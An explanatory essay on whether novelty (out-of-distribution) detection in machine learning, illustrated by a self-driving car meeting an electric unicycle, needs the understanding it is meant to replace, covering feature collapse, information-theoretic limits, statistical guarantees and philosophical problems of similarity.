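# Whether detecting novelty requires the understanding it is meant to replace

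## The argument and the terms it needs

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input differs in kind from a system's training data or from the inputs it has processed before. In machine learning it is mostly called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Engineers want it mainly as a safety measure for machines that work where nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up.

Suppose a company finished training a driverless car in 2010. The first standing electric unicycle went on sale a year later. It has one motorised wheel with a pedal on each side, and the rider stands upright and leans to control the speed. Fast models now exceed 75 km/h. From the front, the car's camera shows an upright person with a small dark object between the ankles. If the software classes that person as a pedestrian, it predicts walking pace, and the car may turn across the path of a rider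 moving at the speed of traffic.

Electric scooters are nearly a real example of this case. Their riders look much like pedestrians but can reach 45 km/h, and *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022) warns that detectors can mistake one for the other, especially when the rider is partly hidden. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (2021) addresses this problem by training a second network to pick out scooter riders among the people found by an existing detector. Its precision and recall were above 0.9, but only because somebody already knew about scooters and had collected pictures of them. Data on such vehicles is still scarce, and according to *MicroVision* (2026), most detection research on vulnerable road users has dealt with pedestrians and cyclists. More generally, the workshop paper *2COOOL* (2025) describes current self-driving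 systems as good with predefined objects in familiar conditions but often poor with obstacles outside their training labels.

No training set can include a vehicle that nobody has invented, but the hope is that novelty detection will let a self-driving car respond safely to one anyway. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who has long worked on the problem, describes the method in an article by the Future of Life Institute. The system computes an anomaly score for each object and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It then takes a preset safety action, such as slowing down and pulling off the road. In *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024), the alarm instead triggers a request for a human to take over. Either way, the system only has to determine whether an object is novel. It does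 not have to identify a unicycle or predict how its rider will move, and the same response would serve for a loose sofa or a carnival float.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the representation (or embedding). The rest of the network computes its output from this representation. Here, *x* is a camera image, *e* is the encoder and *z* = *e*(*x*) is the representation. A detector computes a novelty score *s*(*z*) and flags the image when the score passes a threshold.

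One simple score is the distance from *z* to the nearest representation of a training image. Another is −log *P*(*z*), where *P* is a probability density fitted to the training data, so the score is large where training data was rare. A third kind of score uses the classifier's confidence and treats an input as novel when no known category gets a high probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network computes this confidence from the representation too, so two inputs with the same representation get the same confidence.

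An invented example shows how researchers grade detectors. A car's detector scores twenty ordinary street images and four images of electric unicycles. Ten of the ordinary images score 1, nine score 3, and one, of a cyclist half hidden by a van, scores 7. The unicycles score 2, 8, 8 and 9.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Pairing each of the 4 unicycles with each of the 20 ordinary images gives 80 pairs. The unicycle with a score of 2 scores higher than ten of the ordinary images, and the other three unicycles score higher than all twenty, so the AUROC is 70/80, or 0.875.

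FPR@95 (FPR is "false positive rate", with "familiar" as the positive answer) is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better. At a threshold of 5, the detector accepts nineteen of the twenty ordinary images (95%) and one unicycle in four, so FPR@95 is 25%.

The detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.875, but it misses the unicycle, which scored 2. To catch it, the engineers would have to lower the threshold below 2. The detector would then also flag ten of the twenty ordinary images, and a car using that setting would stop for half of the ordinary things it met.

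Inputs can also be novel through a semantic shift or a covariate shift. A semantic shift changes what is there, for example by adding a new kind of vehicle. A covariate shift changes only how things look, as fog or a new camera does. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define these for an input *X* and its category *C*: covariate shift alters *P*(*X*) but not *P*(*C*|*X*), while semantic shift alters *P*(*C*|*X*). They complain that the standard large benchmarks mix the two, which makes it hard to know what a good score measures. Researchers also distinguish near from far novelty by how much the new thing resembles the training categories. If pedestrians are a training category, a unicyclist is near novelty, which is generally harder to detect.

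### Why an unfamiliar situation can look familiar

The argument against the hope has four steps.

1. A detector computes its novelty score from the representation, so the score cannot reflect anything the encoder has left out.
2. Training shapes the encoder to keep what served the training task and puts no pressure on it to keep the rest.
3. What makes a new situation new may never have served that task.
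4. The encoder can therefore map a new situation onto the same representation as a familiar one, or nearly the same, and the detector will then pass it as familiar.

Researchers call this mapping feature collapse. When the collapse is complete, no score *s* can distinguish the new input from the old one, because if *e*(new) = *e*(old), then *s*(*e*(new)) = *s*(*e*(old)).

Comparing images by the ordinary distance between their pixels is not useful for detecting novelty, according to Dietterich's slides *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025). An empty street at noon and the same street at dusk differ in almost every pixel, while a child stepping into the road at noon changes only a few. Deep networks became attractive for novelty detection because they learn their own features, but Dietterich notes the drawback that a network learns only the features its training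 task needs.

Li and colleagues isolated this drawback in an experiment. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then presented dogs as the novelty. The training task did not require the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the network's representations of the two overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. People tell dogs from cats at a glance, so the failure came from what the network had learned, not from any deep similarity between the animals.

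Collapse can also make a detector miss obvious novelties. When a network learns to tell diseases apart in X-ray images, the fact that an image is an X-ray is useless for diagnosis, because every training image shares it. But that fact would help a detector reject a holiday photograph. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) attributes the failure of leading detectors on medical and satellite images, where all the training data comes from one domain, to this kind of collapse. The problem can also occur when a network is trained without category labels. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) describe a network that learned from unlabelled faces. Its representation depended only weakly on the eyebrows and mouth, and a detector built on it failed to pick out unfamiliar expressions.

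Because its third step uses the word "may", the argument establishes that a new situation can look familiar inside the system, but not how often this happens. A network that has learned to separate three categories keeps very little information about the world, while one that has learned thousands keeps much more, and some of the extra information will happen to distinguish things its makers never thought of. How much of it does so has to be determined by experiment.

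### The encoding claim and the comprehension claim

People who make this argument can mean either of two things. The encoding claim is that a detector's representation must contain information that separates the novel from the familiar. The comprehension claim, which is much stronger, is that detecting the novelty that matters takes about as much understanding as handling it would. Novelty detection remains a less demanding, though imperfect, substitute for understanding if only the encoding claim holds, but it saves almost no effort if the comprehension claim holds.

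The four steps support only the encoding claim, which is like the claim that a doorman must see well enough to tell faces apart. If he can do that and knows the tenants by sight, he can spot a stranger without knowing what the stranger wants.

Encoding a novelty is necessary for detecting it, but not sufficient. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared ordinary detectors, fitted only on familiar data, with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelty to test whether the information was present at all. Across 19 settings, the linear classifier separated novel from familiar with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. In the hardest case, where the novelty was posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.88 and the ordinary detectors only 0.51 to 0.60. The information was present, but nothing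 in the familiar data indicated where to look for it.

The comprehension claim instead gets its strength from the way "notice and stop" combines three jobs: noticing a difference, judging whether it matters, and knowing what to do about it. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) gives two cases that show why noticing and judging are separate jobs. A robot meets a corridor in a colour absent from its training data, and a simulated robot car meets traffic cones it has never encountered. Both inputs are novel, but only the cones should change what the machine does. A detector that flags both does not distinguish novelty that matters from novelty that doesn't, and a car that relied on it would brake for every new billboard. Li and colleagues make a related point about covariate shift. In many applications people want the system to cope with a noisy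 image or a different hospital's scanner, and designers deliberately build networks to disregard such changes.

Even a preset action such as stopping relies on some grasp of the surroundings, because stopping is safe only in some places. A car that halts on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway has made matters worse. Judging is harder still with semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of individually familiar things, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. Judging and acting can require understanding, but that alone doesn't establish the comprehension claim. It must also be true that a crude judgement, one that leads to stopping too often, would not be worth having.

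### Dietterich's diagram and the dispute over provable safety

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes the problem in terms of four regions. The task is the problem space a system must cover to do its work. The modeled universe is whatever the system's features can represent. The known universe is what its designers know about, and the possible universe, presumably unbounded, holds everything else that could occur. In a narrow AI system, the modeled universe is no larger than the task, because supervised training teaches the system only the features that separate the known categories.

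Dietterich's group ran into this problem when it built a classifier to identify freshwater insects, whose numbers indicate the health of a stream. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier sorted them with about 90% accuracy. But there are about 1,200 freshwater insect species in the United States and 76,000 worldwide, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. In 2011 the group estimated an equal error rate of 20% for telling novel insects from known ones. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector missed a fifth of the novel insects and wrongly flagged a fifth of the known ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until somebody dealt with the novel categories.

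Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, make the modeled universe almost as large as the known one. Dietterich's example is the OneWheel, a one-wheeled electric skateboard. It would still be novel to such a model, but the model should have the features to represent it and so distinguish it from all known objects. If that is right, the modeled universe can extend beyond the known one in places, since features for wheels, boards and standing people can describe a vehicle that no designer had listed. Unknown unknowns remain a problem. These are situations that nobody foresaw and for which the system signals no uncertainty.

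Dietterich made this point in criticizing the LessWrong post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. The post proposes to build a safe car in layers: formally verified low-level software, sensors with known failure rates, and a simple, checkable program that restricts what the neural network may command. The restrictions come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal account of what a car must do to avoid causing accidents. The safety guarantee holds only if, among other things, the sensor data are correct and no pedestrian leaps out where the car cannot avoid them.

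In the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Dietterich wrote that such engineering deals well with known hazards and that perception is the hard part. He said novelty detection relies on "a representation that separates the unknowns from the knowns". Standard density estimators can detect novelty if they have such a representation, but he thinks the separation is impossible to guarantee. He noted that companies market new modes of personal transport all the time, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

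The post's author agreed with that in general but denied that it undermines the narrower goal of a car that does not itself cause accidents under stated assumptions. The author argued that code provably free of known technical flaws is worth writing even though it will not stop a swindler from tricking an employee. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions, and the author retitled the post to match.

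The author's defence of narrow guarantees seems sound, but such a guarantee can hold without protecting the unicyclist. If the perception software labels a fast rider as a pedestrian, the car can obey every rule about pedestrians and still misjudge where the rider will be. The proof then depends on the label being correct, which novelty detection was supposed to check.

Dietterich holds the encoding claim but does not go on to make the comprehension claim. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), he credits foundation models with major improvements and calls anomaly detection methods mature, but insists that "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty". He proposes using broader features and having human organisations watch for what those features miss.

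Opponents of the argument have several replies:

- Encoding is less than understanding, and a network might flag a unicycle merely because few of its familiar features respond, as Dietterich's "familiarity hypothesis" proposes.
- Raw data may suffice, if a detector can model the images directly and bypass an encoder that some narrow task has shaped.
- Broad pretraining may supply the separating features in advance, although Li and colleagues find that it reduces the errors without removing them.
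- A system can watch its own behavior, since failed predictions or erratic plans may betray trouble that the representation of the scene does not.
- Another model or a person can supply the understanding, so that the car only has to ask for help in time.

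## What can be proved about novelty detection

In a toy version of the unicycle problem, each camera image consists of two bits. The first, *x*₁, records whether the person ahead is on the left or right side of the road. The second, *x*₂, is 0 for a pedestrian and 1 for someone on an electric unicycle. The bits are independent, and both pedestrians and unicyclists are on the left half the time. The car is trained to report the side, and its encoder keeps only the bit needed for that, *z* = *x*₁.

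Pedestrians are familiar here and unicyclists are novel. Because *z* contains only "left" or "right", a detector can only give one score to each. Suppose "left" gets the higher score. A random unicyclist then outscores a random pedestrian when the unicyclist is on the left and the pedestrian is on the right, which happens with probability 1/4. They tie half the time, and the AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so the AUROC is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5. Reversing the scores or making them equal also gives 0.5, so no detector that uses only *z* can do better.

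The result depends on the bits being independent. If 90% of unicyclists kept to the left, the same detector would reach an AUROC of 0.70, although the encoder would still record nothing about wheels. Real novelties often come with other unusual features, such as their position or background, and a detector built on a narrow encoder can detect these without encoding what makes the input novel.

### Why training can discard the novel feature

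Two quantities from information theory generalize the toy case. The entropy *H*(*A*) measures uncertainty about *A* in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for something that never varies. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*B*) is how much learning *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. In the toy case, *I*(*x*₁; *z*) = 1 and *I*(*x*₂; *z*) = 0. A score computed from *z* cannot carry more information about *x*₂ than *z* does, because processing cannot create information.

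A representation is sufficient for a task *y* if it keeps everything in the input that bears on the answer, or formally if *I*(*x*; *y*|*z*) = 0. It is also minimal if one could compute it from any other sufficient representation, which means that it carries nothing extra. The information bottleneck, a theory of learning that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced, models training as a search for the encoder with the lowest value of

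*L* = *I*(*x*; *z*) − β*I*(*z*; *y*).

The first term penalises the size of the representation, the second rewards its usefulness for the task, and β sets the balance. If the training images show pedestrians and unicyclists in equal numbers and β is 2, the four simplest encoders compare as follows:

| The encoder keeps | *I*(*x*; *z*) | *I*(*z*; *y*) | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| both bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
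| the side only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| the vehicle only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The encoder that keeps only the side has the lowest *L*. Also keeping the second bit adds one bit of size without improving anything.

Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call label blindness. Their theorem concerns networks that learn without category labels, from a training task such as working out how far a photograph has been rotated. They assume that this task depends only on *x*₁, that the labels separating familiar from novel depend only on *x*₂, and that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent.

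1. All sufficient representations carry the same information about the training task, so the second term of *L* is the same for all of them. They differ only in the first term, which for an encoder without randomness is simply *H*(*z*).
2. A representation that depends only on *x*₂ is not sufficient, because *x*₂ has no bearing on the task.
3. A representation that depends on both *x*₁ and *x*₂ spends bits on *x*₂ that the task does not use, so its *H*(*z*) is above the minimum.
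4. The best representation therefore depends on *x*₁ alone, which means that *I*(*x*₂; *z*) = 0.
5. A different choice of familiar categories would not change this. Removing every image with certain values of *x*₂ leaves the distribution of *x*₁ as it was, so the network faces the same task and ends up with the same kind of representation.

Any detector that works from this representation does no better than chance. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) had earlier shown that whenever a representation drops some information, one can construct a label that depends on what it dropped. That result is broader but weaker. Together the two results rule out a label-free detector that works for every possible division into familiar and novel. They don't establish how often the divisions people care about are ones on which such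 a detector fails.

To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the categories in three image collections and used them as the novelties. The collections contained human faces sorted by expression, cars sorted by make, model and year, and dishes of food. Familiar and novel images then look alike in almost everything except the label. These are the AUROCs:

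| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Distance, after learning to match altered copies of an image | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Distance, after learning to recognise rotations | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction error of a diffusion model | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Pretrained image-and-text model, best of three scores | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

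The three methods without labels are close to guessing, except for the 0.61 on food. The last row shows how much the results depend on what a network has learned. That network's pretraining images often had captions naming a car's make and model. But an image paired with "angry" might show a fist and no face, and the network did badly on expressions. Even the classifier trained with labels accepted 81% to 89% of the novel images as familiar at the usual threshold.

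After training on faces, the matching method detected distant novelties easily, distinguishing faces from a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with an AUROC of 0.997. It also scored 0.78 on held-out categories from that set, where the classes look less alike. These results fit the theorem, which covers only novelties that have nothing to do with the training task, because features that separate a face from a truck can be useful for matching faces. A detector can therefore do very well on ordinary benchmarks and still miss the novelties nearest to its training data.

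Those near novelties are hard to exclude in advance. Yang and colleagues prove that after any finite random sample, the next input still has a positive chance of having a label missing from the sample. This result is weak by itself, because the chance could be tiny and would shrink with more data. They make a stronger practical point that nobody can sample at random with respect to time. A collection of diseases made today, however large, contains no future diseases, just as the car's training set from 2010 contained no electric unicycles.

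### Domain feature collapse

The X-ray classifier showed that labels do not remove the problem. *Domain Feature Collapse* adapts the proof to such classifiers, whose labelled training images all come from one domain. It splits the input into domain features *x*_d, which show that the image is an X-ray, and class features *x*_y, which show the disease. The two are independent by definition.

A representation built only from domain features cannot identify the disease, and one built from both domain and class features is larger than necessary. The best representation, *z*, uses only class features, so it contains no information about the domain features *x*_d, or *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0. The paper gives the example of a classifier that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because colour never mattered during training.

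As a remedy, the paper tests a separate filter built on a network pretrained on varied images. The filter removes most of the errors on images from other domains, but not the errors on new classes within the domain.

### How errors grow as information shrinks

Both theorems describe a representation that retains exactly nothing about the novelty. Real networks will usually retain something, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says how much error must remain. Let *e* be the chance that a detector gives the wrong answer. With only two possible answers, familiar and novel, the inequality reduces to

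*H*_b(*e*) ≥ *H*(*y*) − *I*(*z*; *y*),

where *y* is now the correct answer and *H*_b(*e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*.

A representation that retains only a trace of the relevant feature is not much better for detecting novelty than one that retains none. Suppose familiar and novel inputs are equally likely, so *H*(*y*) is 1 bit, and the representation retains 0.1 bits of information about which is which. Then *H*_b(*e*) must be at least 0.9, so the error rate is at least about 32%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the representation retains 0.5 bits, the error rate is at least about 11%, and an error rate of 1% requires about 0.92 bits.

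This calculation depends on having equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs. If only one input in a hundred is novel, a detector that calls everything familiar is wrong 1% of the time but misses every novel input, so a low overall error rate doesn't show that a detector can recognize novelty. Fano's inequality puts a lower bound on the overall error rate, not on the share of novel inputs missed.

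The inequality also works in only one direction. Too little information guarantees a high error rate, but the error rate can be high even when there is plenty of information, as Balachandran's newsgroup experiment showed. *Domain Feature Collapse* uses the inequality to turn measured performance into a lower bound on the information in the representation. If a detector separates two equally common groups with 11% error, the representation must hold at least half a bit about them. A bad detector gives only a low lower bound, and the true amount could be anything above it. The paper acknowledges this and says that its experiments do not directly measure or prove that domain information is absent.

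### Where the proofs fall short of real networks

The proofs assume that training finds the smallest sufficient representation, but researchers have disputed for years whether networks do anything like this. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks first fit their training data and then go through a long phase of compression. Yang and colleagues rely on that work when they describe compression as generally applicable to deep networks. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tracing the compression to artificial neurons whose output levels off at both ends. Networks of rectified linear units, the kind most common in image recognition, showed no compression phase, and some networks performed well on new data without compressing.

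*Domain Feature Collapse* concedes that a network with many spare parameters and little regularisation may not reach the minimum. It claims only that some compression always happens, which is plausible but doesn't determine which information is lost.

The toy case shows another gap, which would remain even if training compressed perfectly. The training objective *L* can be the same for an encoder that makes detection trivial and one that makes it impossible. A car trained in 2010 met only pedestrians, so *x*₂ was 0 in every training image. Because that bit never varies, an encoder that keeps only the side and one that keeps both bits carry the same information about the training images, and *L* is the same for both. When the car meets its first unicycle, the encoder that keeps both bits produces a representation that no training image had, and a simple distance score would flag it. The encoder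 that keeps only the side gives the unicycle the same representation as a pedestrian on that side, so no score based on the representation can tell them apart.

The conclusion that *z* is blind to a new domain therefore also requires the encoder to treat values of *x*_d that never occurred in training the same way it treats the values that did. The corresponding assumption seems safer for label blindness, because expressions vary in the training data, and a network that has learned to ignore eyebrows across several expressions will probably ignore them in a new one. When the domain is constant during training, the network never has to learn to ignore changes in domain, so its response to a holiday photograph depends on its architecture, its starting weights and chance.

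The proofs firmly support the second step of the argument, that training puts no pressure on an encoder to keep information its task does not use. They give weaker support to the idea that the encoder will lose that information, and they have no bearing on the comprehension claim. The encoder that keeps both bits detects a unicycle by checking whether the second bit is 0. It does this without any information about how fast unicycles go or how their riders steer.

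### Bounds on false alarms and bounds on misses

Most positive results about novelty detection limit false alarms, which are familiar inputs that the detector flags as novel. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, limits them with almost no assumptions. For example, a tester can set aside 99 familiar images that were not used in training and compute their novelty scores. If the next image is also familiar and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A detector that flags the image only when its score is among the five highest will therefore raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

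The reasoning does not involve novel images, so it sets no limit on how many of them the detector misses. In the toy case, with ties broken at random, the method would flag 5% of pedestrians, as guaranteed, but also only 5% of unicyclists, so it would miss 95% of the novelties.

A limit on misses requires some knowledge of how novel inputs score. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found a way to get that knowledge without labelled examples of novelty. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the result is within a chosen margin with high probability. They extended the work in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022). Dietterich co-authored both papers, which use his group's problem of sorting freshwater insects as their running example.

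The method uses two collections. One is clean and holds only known categories. The other is an unlabelled mixture, such as everything that came out of a stream, in which a share α of the specimens is novel. Let *F*₀, *F*ₐ and *F*ₘ be the fractions of familiar, novel and mixed specimens that score at or below a given value. The mixture is just a weighted average of the other two,

*F*ₘ = (1 − α)*F*₀ + α*F*ₐ,

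and rearranging gives the fraction that nobody can observe directly:

*F*ₐ = (*F*ₘ − (1 − α)*F*₀)/α.

Suppose 10% of the stream specimens are novel, and that 80% of the clean collection and 72.5% of the stream specimens score at or below some threshold. Then *F*ₐ = (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8)/0.1 = 0.05, so only 5% of the novel specimens score at or below the threshold. The detector catches the other 95%, but it also flags 20% of the known insects. This calculation doesn't require anyone to have identified a novel specimen.

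With finite samples these fractions are estimates, and dividing by a small α magnifies their errors. If the detector is set to catch 95% of novelties, the theorem gives a sample size large enough to be 95% confident of catching at least 90%. That size is about 315,000 specimens in each collection when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found these numbers larger than necessary, but small samples with few novelties missed the target.

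The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, as the toy case shows. If the score carries no information, familiar and novel inputs have the same distribution of scores, so the only way to catch 95% of novelties is to flag 95% of all inputs, which makes the guarantee worthless even though it holds. In experiments on six standard data sets, the share of familiar inputs flagged ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending mainly on how well the detector separated familiar from novel inputs. The share was higher still on images, particularly in a test with 200 known and 800 novel categories.

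Someone also has to supply α, the fraction of novelties in the mixture. An upper limit is enough, provided familiar inputs do not tend to score as more novel than the mixture, but it needs to be close to the true value. Overstating α by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by as much as 25 percentage points. α cannot be determined from the data alone, because a mixture consistent with 10% novelties is also consistent with 20% if half of them score exactly like familiar inputs.

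The most important assumption for the driverless car is that later novelties come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. This is reasonable for stream insects, because next month's unknown species will be much like this month's. But a mixture of street scenes recorded in 2010 contains novelties such as prams, horses and parade floats, and a threshold set to catch 95% of them carries no guarantee for later novelties such as electric unicycles.

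In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what is possible with familiar data alone. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets close to the best available detector whatever novelties turn up. They prove that it is not learnable in general. One obstacle is that the same input could be either familiar or novel. The right call then depends on how common novelties are and how they are distributed, which can't be learned from familiar data. An embedding can create this overlap where the raw images had none, as happens in feature collapse. They also prove impossibility results for cases without overlap, when the set of detectors under consideration is too limited for the range of possible inputs. Their positive results cover restricted settings, such as a finite set of possible inputs together with a rich enough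 set of detectors.

### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Detecting novelty is only a means to avoiding disaster, and a line of work by Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, addresses that goal directly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces a sequence of *T* situations. In each situation, the agent either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole sequence. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of situations.

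The main assumption, called local generalization, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation *x* and copies what the mentor would do in *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖, where *L* is a constant and ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, the goal cannot be achieved in general. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section is useless in the next. For example, with a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, a wrong action carries on average a 1-in-40,000 chance of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is then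 roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The positive theorem applies when the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn. Formally, the mentor's policy must come from a known class of limited complexity, and for some of these classes the situations must also not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answers. This limits how many mistakes it makes.
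- Before following the chosen policy, it looks for the nearest past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too far away, it asks for help. This limits how much any one mistake can cost.

Together these bring both the regret and the rate of asking to zero in the long run, though this may take a very long time. With *n* dimensions, the number of questions grows in proportion to *T* raised to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million situations would call for about 100,000 questions in one dimension and 720,000 in ten. Neural network representations often have hundreds of dimensions, where the formula allows the agent to ask almost every time.

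*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where an action can permanently rule out good outcomes and nobody resets the agent. The agent has to earn a high reward as well as avoid trouble. The result again assumes local generalization.

All this is not a strong reply to the encoding claim, because the agent doesn't work out for itself which situations are unfamiliar. The distance in the second part of the algorithm is the novelty detector, and the proof assumes it. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm can run without information about how the features represent a situation, because it only computes distances to the situation's nearest neighbours, and they suggest that an ordinary OOD score could serve as the distance. But the distances still have to come from a representation in which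 local generalization holds.

Feature collapse can violate local generalization. If the encoder gives a unicyclist and a pedestrian the same representation, the distance between them is 0, and local generalization then requires the mentor's action for the pedestrian to be exactly as safe for the unicyclist as the mentor's action for the unicyclist. Where that is false, the theorem does not apply, and the agent will not ask for help because the unicyclist exactly matches a pedestrian it has already seen. The theorem shows that a good measure of similarity is enough to avoid catastrophe when a competent mentor is available, but it does not show how to obtain such a measure.

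Plaut writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the algorithm requires "perfectly computing similarity distances between states, which is unrealistic", and he lists as an open question whether standard detectors compute suitable similarities. His example is a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would put a 3 mm spot next to a 3.1 mm one, and local generalization might fail. A better representation would place them far apart, but to construct it, somebody or something must already have learned that 3 mm matters. Here the encoding claim begins to merge with the comprehension claim.

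*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either commit to a policy it already has or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Unfamiliarity is measured as distance from a central point where the policy is known to work. The agent observes this distance exactly, so novelty detection is perfect by assumption. Rewards change only gradually with distance.

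Under these conditions a cautious agent can learn. It explores within a trusted region around the central point, stops committing where it has evidence of harm, and makes the region larger the more rounds it expects to face. Its average shortfall against the best possible choices goes to zero when all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Caution is necessary when the inputs' average distance from the central point is infinite, because for some reward function any agent that commits in the first round without checking then has an infinite expected loss.

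Their other impossibility result shows that an agent can recognise unfamiliar inputs without knowing how to respond to them. Suppose every input is at distance *T* from the centre, where *T* is the number of rounds. In one possible world the policy works perfectly at that distance and earns 1 each round. In another it earns 1 − *LT* each round. The agent can tell the two apart only by committing to the policy. If it never commits, it misses out on *T* in the good world, and if it commits even once, it loses about *LT* in the bad one. Knowing exactly how unfamiliar the inputs are doesn't help it choose. Always abstaining is safe, but only because the model assumes so, and the model leaves out cases where stopping is dangerous, such as a car on a railway crossing.

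## Detection from raw data: similarity and density

The four-step argument concerns what an encoder discards. A detector that works directly on the camera image avoids this problem, because the image still contains the unicycle's wheel and pedals. The proofs of label blindness don't apply to it either, since they concern learned representations. The detector still needs a measure of resemblance that the images themselves don't provide, even though determining whether a new image resembles past ones seems to require no understanding of streets.

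### Resemblance in which respects?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued against the idea that things are simply alike or unlike in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). The blog Evolving Thoughts quotes his line "Similarity, I submit, is insidious" alongside a passage from Plato in which Protagoras says that everything resembles everything else in some way, even white and black. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, which two suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A spectator may compare them by shape, colour and make, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going.

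One of Goodman's strictures is that similarity can't explain how people predict new cases from old ones. His earlier "grue" puzzle shows why. An emerald is grue if it is first examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. From 2030, a detector that records colour will flag a newly found blue emerald as novel, while one that records grueness will accept it and flag a green one. The past data fit both detectors equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires first distinguishing predicates that carry over to new cases from those that do not.

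Another stricture is that counting shared properties does not measure similarity. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 as the "ugly duckling theorem", so called because it makes a duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Take two pedestrians, Ann and Bob, and a unicyclist, Uma. A predicate is either true or false of each of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates:

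| The predicate is true of | Ann and Bob agree | Ann and Uma agree | Bob and Uma agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann | no | no | yes |
| Bob | no | yes | no |
| Uma | yes | no | no |
| Ann and Bob | yes | no | no |
| Ann and Uma | no | yes | no |
| Bob and Uma | no | no | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes |

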